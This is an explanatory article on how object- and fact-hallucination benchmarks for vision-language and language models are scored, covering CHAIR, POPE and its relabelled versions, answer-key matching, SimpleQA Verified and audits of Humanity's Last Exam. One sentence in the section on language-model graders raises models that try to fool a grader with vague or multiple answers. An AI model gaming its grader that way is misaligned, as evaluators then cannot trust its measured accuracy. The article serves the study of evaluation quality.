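The paper's abstract gives the first two differences as "13.6% more" and "30.8% more" hallucinated objects, but they are percentage points. In relative terms ALOHa is right about three times as often on both sets. (Its figures for the three parts of nocaps-FOIL are all between 47% and 49%, so 45.2% can't be their average. The discrepancy is small beside the gap to CHAIR.)

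Both measures do badly on HAT, partly because its annotators also marked wrong verbs, numbers and positions, which a measure of objects cannot catch. The annotators were also told to mark words that the picture could neither confirm nor contradict, such as "smiling" for a child seen from behind. HAT therefore treats unsupported words as hallucinations, just as a closed-world reference does.

CHAIR does best on FOIL because the swapped words come from COCO's own categories, so its string match recognises each one and finds no such object in the reference. The same swaps are hard for ALOHa because it gives credit for near-synonyms, which means it can also give credit to a wrong object that is similar to the right one. "Bus" and "car" are close in meaning, so a bus that replaces a car can get a respectable similarity score. In one of the Flickr30k examples, ALOHa gave a high score to an invented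 electric guitar because the reference had an acoustic one.

ALOHa also needs a complete reference. It gave "cloudy sky" a fairly low score of 0.45 in a caption that annotators had found correct, because the reference didn't mention the clouds. Its detector can do little to fill such gaps because it recognises only COCO's categories, so ALOHa depends almost entirely on the human captions. When Petryk and colleagues removed the detector, localisation accuracy on HAT fell from 20.3% to 19.6%, and it was also 19.6% when they replaced the detector with human-made object labels.

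The closed-world assumption is harder to defend for ALOHa than for CHAIR. COCO's annotators set out to mark every category present, whereas people who write captions mention what strikes them. Five sentences about a kitchen aren't meant to cover the tiles, the kettle and the light switch. An open vocabulary lets an evaluation catch an invented chandelier, but the evaluation can also wrongly flag any true detail the captions omit. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that with sparse captions, ALOHa does worse than measures that compare the text directly with the image.

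### Pictures made to order

OpenCHAIR, which Ben-Kish and colleagues introduced in 2024, creates the reference captions before the images. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), a language model writes a varied set of captions and an image generator turns them into pictures. A language model also replaces the synonym list, so the test can cover objects that COCO never included. Because the pictures are new, the tested model can't have seen them in training.

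*AdaIAT* (2026), which runs the test on 2,000 images, gives the scoring rule. The judge labels each object in a model's description as real, hallucinated or uncertain, and the rate is:

hallucinated objects ÷ (hallucinated objects + real objects)

Leaving out uncertain objects avoids some false alarms, but the rate then depends on how readily the judge labels an object uncertain. Suppose a description names 20 objects, and the judge labels 12 real, three hallucinated and five uncertain. The reported rate is 3 out of 15, or 20%. If all five uncertain objects were in the picture, the true rate would be 15%, and if none were, it would be 40%. A detailed description is likely to contain more uncertain objects than a plain one.

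Generated images can also introduce errors. An image generator may leave out something its caption asked for, in which case a model gets credit for reporting the missing object but not for correctly describing what is there. The generator also adds details the caption didn't specify. A caption about a chef making soup will produce a whole kitchen, and a judge that sees only the caption can't check what is on the shelves. Generated images may also be easier or harder to describe than photographs, so a rate measured on them may not hold for photographs.

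### Five hundred photographs

CHAIR is still a standard test. *OPERA* (2023) ran it on 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (May 2026) used the same set-up, "following prior work", and so did Hu and colleagues in November 2026. *VIGOR* (November 2026) reports CHAIR at two caption lengths.

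Researchers have decent reasons to use fixed object lists. String matching is free and gives the same result every time. Petryk and colleagues spent about $120 on fees for their experiments and warn that ALOHa depends on commercial models, which can change or disappear. A familiar test also lets researchers compare their results with older ones.

Such comparisons are less reliable than they look. With 500 captions, a caption-level rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Limits on caption length also differ. *VIGOR* uses 64 tokens in one setting and 512 in the other, while the other two papers from 2026 use 128 and 140. Hu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates 14.2% of the objects it mentions, while the October study reports 23% or 25%, depending on the size of the model. The October study allowed captions of up to 512 tokens and counted only the first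 mention of each object. Both choices probably raise the rate, since invented objects tend to come late in a caption and real ones are more likely to be mentioned again.

Older results are even harder to compare. The best model that Rohrbach and colleagues tested in 2018 hallucinated 5.4% of the objects it mentioned and had an error in 7.4% of its captions. Hu and colleagues report rates of 8.7% and 27.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a far more capable model. Its object-level rate is 1.6 times as high and its caption-level rate is 3.7 times as high. One would expect this when captions grow from a sentence to a paragraph, since a longer caption has more chances to contain an error.

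## What do wrong labels do to yes-or-no tests of object hallucination?

Asking a model whether an object is in a photograph avoids much of the difficulty of scoring captions, because no program has to work out which words are claims. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced such a test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, after finding that CHAIR scores depended on how they worded the request. LLaVA hallucinated 10.5% of the objects it mentioned when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". The same model's main score on POPE varied by only two points across four wordings of the question. But POPE still needs a correct answer to each question, and it takes those answers from the COCO labels.

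### Three objects present, three absent

POPE uses 500 COCO photographs that have several labelled objects each, with six questions per photograph of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three questions name objects from the labels, so the expected answer is "yes". The other three name objects that the labels do not include, and the expected answer is "no". The test comes in three versions, which share the photographs and the "yes" questions but choose the absent objects differently:

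- The random version draws them at random from the unlabelled categories.
- The popular version takes the categories that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version takes those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene.

Li and colleagues added the two harder versions because models tend to invent common objects. In descriptions by four models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects came from COCO's ten most frequent categories.

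The "no" questions rely on the closed-world assumption. Nobody checked that the snowboarding photograph has no skis. If the annotators overlooked a pair, a model that correctly answers "yes" gets a false positive, which POPE counts as a hallucination. If a "yes" label is wrong, as with the parsley labelled "broccoli", a correct "no" is scored as a miss.

POPE's main score is F1, which here treats "yes" as the answer to be found:

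F1 = 2 × correct "yes" answers ÷ (2 × correct "yes" answers + wrong "yes" answers + wrong "no" answers)

This formula favours models that tend to answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7%, while one that always answers "no" scores zero. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions of the test.

POPE and its variants are still in use. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses 27,000 questions, 9,000 on COCO images and the rest on images from A-OKVQA and GQA. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds a similar test from Pascal VOC, whose labels cover 20 categories, and also uses the labels to decide which objects are absent. Results can also differ in how researchers extract a "yes" or "no" from the model. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* could not determine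 which method researchers had used for any of the published results it surveyed.

### Looking at the photographs again

For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on whether the answer to each question was yes, no or ambiguous. Each row below covers 1,500 questions. The paper gives percentages, and the counts are calculated from its results.

| Original label | Version | Wrong | Ambiguous |
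|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 139 (9.3%) | 207 (13.8%) |
| No | Random | 5 (0.3%) | 19 (1.3%) |
| No | Popular | 39 (2.6%) | 66 (4.4%) |
| No | Adversarial | 33 (2.2%) | 109 (7.3%) |

Across the three versions, 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Most wrong "yes" labels came from lookalikes or related objects, such as a kite carried over someone's shoulder that an annotator had labelled "umbrella". Wrong "no" labels came from objects that are hard to see, like the chairs behind a tennis player. Many ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a vehicle at an airport counts as a car.

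Wrong "no" labels are more common in the popular and adversarial versions because those versions ask about objects that are more likely to be present. Suppose annotators overlook a category in one of every 20 photographs that contain it. If a category is in 40% of photographs, they overlook it in 2% of all photographs, and it is truly absent from 60%. A photograph without the label then has a 3.2% chance (2 in 62) of containing the object. For a category that is in only 1% of photographs, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Most randomly drawn categories are rare, so drawing at random produces fewer wrong labels. Choosing objects that usually appear together has the same effect as choosing frequent ones, since a kitchen without a labelled refrigerator may well have an unlabelled one.

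Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, after correcting wrong labels in POPE and removing ambiguous questions. On their version of the random set, GPT-4o's recall rose from 78% to 89%, and the precision of its "yes" answers fell from 92% to 90%. They don't report how many labels they changed. One of their examples is a computer monitor labelled "TV", which COCO's definition allows. The error rate therefore depends partly on whose definition the relabellers use. The everyday meaning seems fairer for this test, because a model asked about a TV isn't given COCO's definition.

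### The same answers under two sets of labels

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 models with the old and new labels, dropping the ambiguous questions from the new set. Two sizes of one model, InternVL2.5, show what changed. These are their results on the random version:

| | 26B, old labels | 26B, new labels | 78B, old labels | 78B, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" answers | 1,402 | 1,150 | 1,246 | 1,090 |
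| Wrong "yes" answers (false positives) | 60 | 111 | 12 | 33 |
| Wrong "no" answers | 98 | 9 | 254 | 69 |
| F1 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 90.4% | 95.5% |

Correcting the labels raised the 26B model's false positives from 60 to 111, although its answers were the same. Its hallucination rate, as a share of the "no" questions, rose from 4.0% to 6.9%. Comparing the counts across the three versions shows that the model had answered "yes" to between 51 and 75 of the 139 questions whose "yes" label was wrong. POPE had counted all of these hallucinations as correct answers.

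Wrong labels had penalised the larger model for correct answers. Of its 254 "no" answers marked wrong, 106 to 118 correctly rejected an object that was not in the picture, and another 72 to 84 concerned ambiguous objects. The model missed an object that was there in only 64 to 69 cases.

Under the old labels, models thus scored higher if they answered "yes" when in doubt. Almost a quarter of the "yes" questions had a wrong or ambiguous label, and the test counted "yes" as correct on all of them. In the random version, only 24 of the 1,500 "no" questions had such a label, so answering "yes" when in doubt lost few points. Averaged over the three versions, the 26B model answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the 78B model to 44%.

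On mean F1, the 26B model fell from 1st to 10th of 17 and the 78B model rose from 12th to 2nd. The ranks exaggerate the change, since the top eight models were within 0.8 points of each other under the old labels. But the 26B model also went from leading the 78B model by 1.4 points to trailing it by 2.8.

The precision and recall rankings changed little. Under both sets of labels, the three PaliGemma models had the highest precision, and a variant of the 26B model had the highest recall and the lowest precision. The same models were cautious under both sets, but F1 penalised caution by a different amount, which changed the balance of precision and recall that scored highest. Precision alone would have shown from the start that the 78B model made fewer false claims in this test.

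In the adversarial version, the 26B model's false positives fell from 361 to 317. Ambiguous questions seem to have contributed more to this drop than wrong "no" labels, which Neuhaus and Hein consider the likely reason. By their counts, 71 to 90 of the original 361 false positives were ambiguous cases that the new set leaves out, while 24 to 29 involved objects that really were in the picture. Hallucinations newly found among the questions originally labeled "yes" offset part of the drop.

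*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked all 137 false positives that PaliGemma, a more cautious model, produced across the three versions. The object was in the picture in 35 cases (26%), and another 31 were ambiguous. That leaves 71 clear hallucinations, about half the original count.

### From errors per question to errors per object

Kaul and colleagues cite an estimate that COCO's labels include about 99% of the categories present in an image. RePOPE's 0.3% error rate for random "no" labels is a share of all unlabelled categories, and each photograph has many of those, so the low rate doesn't mean the labels are more complete than that estimate suggests.

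Suppose each photograph has four labelled categories and 76 unlabelled ones. If 0.33% of the unlabelled categories are in fact present, the annotators missed an average of 0.25 categories per photograph, or about 6% of the 4.25 present. The labels would then cover 94% of the categories present instead of 99%, even though only one in 300 randomly chosen "no" labels is wrong.

This estimate rests on only five wrongly labeled questions. Given sampling error alone, the true rate of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.8%, which would mean annotators overlooked between 2% and 13% of the categories present. At 99% coverage, about one of the 1,500 questions would have a wrong label, so finding five is some evidence that coverage is lower in these photographs. These photographs may not be typical of COCO, because POPE selected images with several objects, where an annotator has more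 to overlook. The estimate also excludes the 19 ambiguous questions.

### All 80 categories

POPE asks about only six objects per photograph. Kaul and colleagues argue that it therefore misses most hallucinations, and they built POPE-C, which asks about all 80 object categories in each of 5,000 COCO images. All eleven models they tested scored much lower on POPE-C than on POPE. For LLaVA-1.5, precision fell from 82% to 59% and F1 from 86% to 70%. For the older LLaVA-1.3, F1 fell from 73% to 14%.

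However, precision falls whenever true "yes" cases become rarer, even if the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose a model confirms 90% of the objects that are present and wrongly accepts 20% of those that are absent, which is roughly how LLaVA-1.5 did on POPE:

| Per photograph | POPE | All 80 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Objects present | 3 | 4 |
| Objects absent | 3 | 76 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 2.7 | 3.6 |
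| Wrong "yes" answers | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Precision | 82% | 19% |

The same answering pattern produces a precision of 82% in one test and 19% in the other. But LLaVA-1.5's precision on POPE-C was 59%. If four categories per image are present, it wrongly accepted only about 3% of the absent ones, compared with 20% on POPE. The additional questions were easier on average, presumably because many were far-fetched, such as whether there was a toaster on a ski slope.

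Asking more questions does find more hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 3% of 76 absent categories, or about 2.4 false claims per photograph, four times the 0.6 found with POPE's three "no" questions. Kaul and colleagues are right that POPE leaves most of a model's possible errors untested, but the fall in precision or F1 does not measure how many errors POPE misses. A model that always answers "yes" would have a precision of 50% on POPE and 5% on POPE-C. LLaVA-1.3's precision on POPE-C was close to that, at 8%.

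POPE-C also depends more on the labels being complete. If annotators overlooked 0.25 categories per photograph, as RePOPE suggests, a model that confirms 86% of what is present would have about 0.2 correct answers per photograph counted as hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5 has 2.4 apparent hallucinations per photograph, so missing labels would account for around 9% of them.

Neither POPE nor POPE-C is a good guide to what models write when nobody asks about a particular object. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation with THRONE, which scores free descriptions, was 0.2 for POPE and 0.4 for POPE-C. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. LLaVA-1.5 described one street scene without mentioning a traffic light, then said it saw one when asked. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because THRONE's main measure gives precision more weight than recall.

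Li and colleagues had found much closer agreement when they compared each model's answers with its own captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had answered "no" about, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned only five of 1,445. This is compatible with the low rank correlation, because a model can mention only objects it would confirm and still confirm many it would never mention. Models that differ in how readily they answer "yes" can therefore rank differently on the two kinds of test.

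### Objects whose absence someone checked

DASH-B, a benchmark by Augustin and colleagues, relies on people to confirm that an object is absent instead of inferring absence from missing labels. The researchers searched a huge collection of web images for pictures that made models report an object that was not there. PaliGemma, for example, mistook baobab trees for sausages and colourful Wellington boots for apples. An automatic object detector removed images that seemed to contain the object. In a manual check of ten of the remaining images for each of 380 objects, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. For the benchmark, two people therefore confirmed that the object was absent from each of 1,341 images covering 70 objects. The researchers added about as many images that do contain the objects.

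Models that had nearly perfect scores on POPE's "no" questions did much worse here:

| Model | Correct on POPE's "no" questions | Correct on DASH-B's "no" questions |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |

Human checking gives good reason to count these errors as hallucinations, but not to treat them as typical. Augustin and colleagues kept only images that had fooled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, so those two models would get every question whose correct answer is "no" wrong. A model similar to either one is likely to do worse than its general reliability would suggest. The selection may also affect rankings. On DASH-B, InternVL2.5-26B correctly rejected 57% of the absent objects and InternVL2.5-78B only 50%, the reverse of their order on RePOPE. Better labels help identify a model's wrong answers on a given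 set of images, but which model looks more reliable still depends partly on the images chosen.

*PVFH-Bench* (October 2026), a newer test, has a model choose the absent objects. Wang, Cui and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-Plus 258 COCO images and told it to name a visible object and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Some questions ask whether the absent object is there. Others assume it is, such as whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the picture. The "no" answers are based on Qwen's judgement of the whole image rather than gaps in COCO's list, so they are wrong if Qwen misses an object that is there.

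Wang and colleagues drew 200 test items, removed repeated labels and checked the rest by hand against the full images. Of 43 objects labelled present, 41 were there, and of 114 labelled absent, 113 were absent. Because the sample is small, one error in 114 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, so the audit doesn't show that these labels are better than POPE's adversarial ones. The audit also included absent objects chosen without regard to similarity, which are easier to rule out than a magazine that looks like a newspaper. It reports labels only as valid or invalid, whereas RePOPE found more ambiguous "no" labels than wrong ones.

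Ten models gave the wrong answer 22% of the time on average when asked directly about the absent lookalikes. That average includes separate runs with reasoning switched on for five of the models. Even if 5% of the labels were wrong, most of those failures would still be real. On the objects labelled present, the models were wrong only 2.6% of the time. Two bad labels in 43 is a rate of 4.7%, which is enough to account for all of those apparent errors.

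## When does an answer key mark a correct answer as a hallucination?

Tests of what a language model knows usually have a grader check whether the model's answer to a question agrees with a stored answer. If it doesn't, and the model hasn't declined to answer, the test counts a hallucination. This method, called reference-answer matching, can count a correct answer as a hallucination when the grader doesn't recognise it in different words, or when the stored answer is false, out of date or only one of several correct ones.

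### Comparing strings

Exact match counts a reply as correct only if it is identical to a stored answer, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. If the stored answer to a question about Michael Jordan's comeback is "1995", exact match marks the reply "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" wrong.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

token F1 = 2 × words in common ÷ (words in the reply + words in the stored answer)

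Without "the", the reply about Jordan has seven words, including the one word in the stored answer, so the score is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The model loses three quarters of the credit because it answered in a sentence.

Partial credit can even favour a false answer over a true one. Suppose the key gives "July 4, 1960" for the day the United States flag got its 50th star. The reply "1960" is correct and scores 0.5, while "July 4, 1959" is wrong and scores 0.67. A correct reply that shares no words with the key scores zero. Jicheng is a former name of Beijing, but one widely used question set doesn't list it, so a model that gives this name fails under both rules. (Some researchers use a similar overlap score, ROUGE, to label answers when they test hallucination detectors.)

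### Regrading by hand

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues measured how much this mattered in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). They drew 301 questions from NQ-open, a set of real Google searches, and collected answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged the 1,490 different answers without knowing which system had produced each one or whether it was in the key. A third person settled the 202 disagreements.

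Most of the systems looked up passages and took a short answer from them, except for two set-ups of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which answered from memory. The model received only the question in the zero-shot set-up, and 64 sample questions with answers before it in the few-shot set-up. The table shows four of the 12 systems. Its last column is the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct answers that exact match rejected.

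| System | Exact match | InstructGPT as grader | Human judgement | *f* of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% | 55% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% | 27% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% | 22% |

Exact match rejected correct answers at very different rates depending on the model. DPR copies its answers from a passage, so they tend to resemble the answer key, and exact match rejected only about a fifth of its correct answers. It rejected more than four fifths of the correct answers from zero-shot InstructGPT. When people graded the answers instead, few-shot InstructGPT took the lead from EMDR², which had ranked first under exact match.

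Style explains much of the difference in exact-match scores between the two InstructGPT set-ups. The sample answers raised the model's exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only 4. Across all 12 systems, the exact-match ranking agreed only weakly with the human ranking. The two rankings ordered about 62% of pairs of systems the same way, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.23 (0 means agreement on half the pairs and 1 means agreement on all of them). The token F1 ranking was somewhat closer to the human one, with a tau of 0.37.

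Across the systems, exact match rejected 493 answers that the judges accepted. Half of these gave the key's answer in different words. About a fifth came from questions with many right answers. One such question asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the key left out the Postal Service. In 15% of cases, the answer was either more or less specific than the key's, and 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong keys. For instance, one key gave the largest ethnic group in Mexico as "K'iche'", a Maya people who live mostly in Guatemala, instead of "Mestizos".

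Keys that allow for variations in wording reduce the problem but don't remove it. On 444 older questions whose keys are patterns instead of fixed strings, automatic matching understated accuracy by 10 points on average, compared with 24 on NQ-open. On those older questions, a hand-built system from 2002 still scored higher than both InstructGPT set-ups until people regraded the answers.

When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as a grader, it did better than exact match, rejecting only 149 of the 493 correct answers. But it also accepted wrong answers. InstructGPT's own answers in the zero-shot set-up tended to be long, with extra detail. Human judges had marked 86 of them wrong, and 47 of those 86 contained claims that could not be attributed to any source. As a grader, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, and so ranked the zero-shot set-up well ahead of the few-shot one, the reverse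 of the human ranking. GPT-4, the strongest grader they tried, accepted nine of the 47.

The human verdicts can also be disputed. For example, Kamalloo and colleagues present the answer that Jack Nicholson won the best-actor Oscar in 1975 as false. He won it in 1976, but for a film released in 1975, so the verdict depends on how one reads the question.

### What a better grader cannot fix

By 2025 language models had become very good at judging whether a reply matches a stored answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a grader the question, the stored answer and a model's reply, and asked whether the reply matched. They first tried this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. They measured the grader's agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's pi, which is 0 for chance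 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the stored answer, Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.97 and DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times larger, reached 0.98. Without the stored answer, DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72.

On exam questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro that need answers in words, recent graders agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. This agreement again depended on the graders having the stored answer. When strong models judged replies without it, more than 80% of their errors were replies they accepted but people had marked wrong.

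A grader that relies this heavily on the key also repeats its mistakes. The human annotators in this study also compared replies with the stored answers, because nobody could have solved questions from so many fields unaided. Their agreement with the graders therefore shows that models compare answers well, not that the stored answers are true. Chandak and colleagues also kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single right answer, which removed more than half of the questions. They didn't test models that try to fool the grader with vague or multiple answers.

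The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues suggests that grading with a language model reduces grader errors but doesn't solve the problem of faulty questions or stored answers. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules, grader errors accounted for 88 of the 130 apparent failures that the physicists checked. On two other benchmarks, where a language model does some or all of the grading, grader errors accounted for only 7 of 120, and faulty questions or stored answers accounted for 104.

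If the key lists "K'iche'", even a flawless grader will reject "Mestizos". Kamalloo and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled wrong keys and ambiguous questions barely better than exact match did. A key that lists only one of several right answers causes the same problem. One question in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, asks for the lowest energy of a model of a magnet but doesn't specify which of two standard conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a key with a single number can match only one.

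Some answer keys were correct when written but have since become outdated. NQ-open asks when the next episode of the series *iZombie* will air, and Kamalloo and colleagues accept both 26 February and 7 May 2018, depending on when someone asks. Jiang and colleagues found that outdated answers are common in popular benchmarks. Scientific progress can also make a key outdated. AI agents have now solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, so grading against a key that still lists it as open would count a well-informed model's answer as a hallucination.

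An outdated answer key favours models trained on equally old data. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly as of their training dates, one before the facts changed and one after. If a tenth of the key is out of date, the older model still scores 80%, but the newer one scores 72%. A developer who compared the scores would conclude that the update had made the model hallucinate more.

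### Cleaning up SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 with questions meant to have one short, indisputable answer that doesn't change over time. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes the grading instructions for its revised version. One example asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because it contradicts the key. A reply that wavers between "Malia and Sasha" and "Malia and Jackie" counts as not attempted because it never commits to an answer.

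The main score is again called F1, but it has nothing to do with shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

A wrong answer costs slightly more than a refusal, because it adds to the attempted questions.

SimpleQA turned out to need cleaning. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. Haas and colleagues first cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,218. They removed near-duplicates and thinned out over-represented topics and answer types. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. Then they turned to the key, and at each step they report the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

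| Step | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before work on the key | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolving conflicts between sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Removing numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepting a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

It is tempting to read the rise from 54.0 to 58.4 as the share of Gemini's correct answers that the old key had rejected. But all the steps except the fourth also change which questions are in the test. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is close to the percentage it got right, and the scores imply that it had been right on only about 31% of the 101 questions removed first. Some of those had bad keys, and others may simply have been hard. Dropping either kind raises the score. (Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers in this step, so the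 31% is approximate.)

Accepting ranges is a better test of the key because the questions stay the same. The gain of 1.9 points corresponds to about 20 answers that the grader had marked wrong. The original instructions required numbers to match the key to its last significant figure. When asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, a model answered 2,111,532. The key had 2,111,578, so the grader marked the answer wrong for a difference of 46.

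The new key accepts any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, although the question asks for the "exact number". The near miss now counts as correct, but a rough guess of 2.1 million would too. Most ranges in the key are much narrower, and small counts still have to be exact.

The last step had the opposite effect. To leave room for improvement, Haas and colleagues discarded 73 questions that all of the leading models they used as a filter had answered correctly. Gemini had been right on nearly all of them, so its F1 fell by 2.8 points with no change in its answers. It ended at 55.6, close to the 55.1 it had on the original SimpleQA, because the effects of cleaner keys and harder questions nearly cancelled out. Comparing only the first and last scores would hide both effects.

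The filter may also have affected models unequally. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick out the hard questions in this step and several earlier ones. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old one, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. A model tends to do worse on questions chosen because it failed them, and closely related models may fail some of the same questions.

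Under the revised instructions, the grader should also ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the key. This keeps the grader from penalizing true details that the key lacks, but false details can also go unpenalized. For example, a model was asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. It correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950. If the dates in the question are right, the model got the year wrong, and it still gets full credit. Haas and colleagues therefore measure how often the direct answer is wrong, but replies can contain false statements much more often than that.

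### Why hard questions collect wrong keys

Removing questions that models can answer raises the share of remaining questions with a wrong answer key. A question with a wrong key looks hard because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will therefore keep nearly all those with wrong keys, while discarding many sound ones.

Imagine 1,000 candidate questions, 30 of them with wrong keys. The filter keeps a question only if every model fails it. The models all fail 30% of the 970 sound questions, which is 291, and they appear to fail all 30 of the others. That leaves 321 questions, and 9.3% of them have wrong keys, up from 3%. The better the models in the filter, the stronger the effect:

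| Sound questions that all models fail | Questions kept, of 1,000 | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 321 | 9% |
| 10% | 127 | 24% |
| 3% | 59 | 51% |
| 1% | 40 | 76% |

The calculation assumes that no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. When models share a misconception with whoever wrote the key, the filter discards some of the questions with wrong keys too. If models matched a third of the wrong keys, the 9% would fall to about 6%.

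*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used such a filter to build a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. The filter rejected any exact-answer question that leading models could solve, and any multiple-choice question on which they did better than random guessing. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. A mistake in the stored answer would have helped a question pass the filter, because correct model answers would have been marked wrong, and the reviewers then had to catch it.

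An audit by the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The filter probably isn't the only cause of the errors, since very hard questions are also hard for the people who write the answers.

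### When the model was right

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of experts review the whole exam. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which isn't used in grading, so these numbers don't mean that most of the keys were wrong.

Some of the wrong keys were plain errors. One placed the damage that causes a paralysed eye nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The key was "less than 1", because rounding on real chips can make the two runs differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the method when rounding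 is ignored.

The seven reported models gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been revised, and 8 to 12 points on the full exam. The ratio of these gains suggests that about a quarter of the exam's questions were revised. The models kept the same order on the full exam, though GPT-5.2 went from 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 5. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 overtook Claude Opus 4.6 for the lead.

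The wrong keys also made models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and took the large gap between confidence and accuracy as a sign of hallucination. On the revised questions, that gap fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2. Flaws in the exam had therefore caused much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used language models to help find suspicious questions and propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but a key revised with models' help may be biased towards the answers that models give.

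Ansari and colleagues checked the 98 of the exam's 202 physics questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Physicists attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or key, four to the grader and eight to the model. They counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as faults, as well as wrong answers in the key. Flawed questions therefore made up at least 43% of all the physics questions and 88% of those the model always failed, which is the kind of concentration the arithmetic above predicts.

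GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the audit, but that increase is a poor measure of how much the faulty questions had distorted the score. Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 faulty questions, and removing any 86 questions on which a model scored zero would raise 47% to 82%. They also didn't examine questions on which the model had sometimes been marked correct, so any wrong key that its answers matched remains in the test.

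Their results on two other sets are more convincing, because the physicists checked questions whether or not the model had failed them. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, they repaired 29 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader and almost the same questions.

CritPt's official answers aren't public, so they worked out their own answers to 56 of its 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol got 83% of those 56 right with the original wording, while its published score on all 70 was 32%. Even if it had failed all 14 unchecked problems, it would have scored 66% overall. Most of the gap must therefore come from the official answers or the way the official evaluation grades replies, rather than from the choice of problems.

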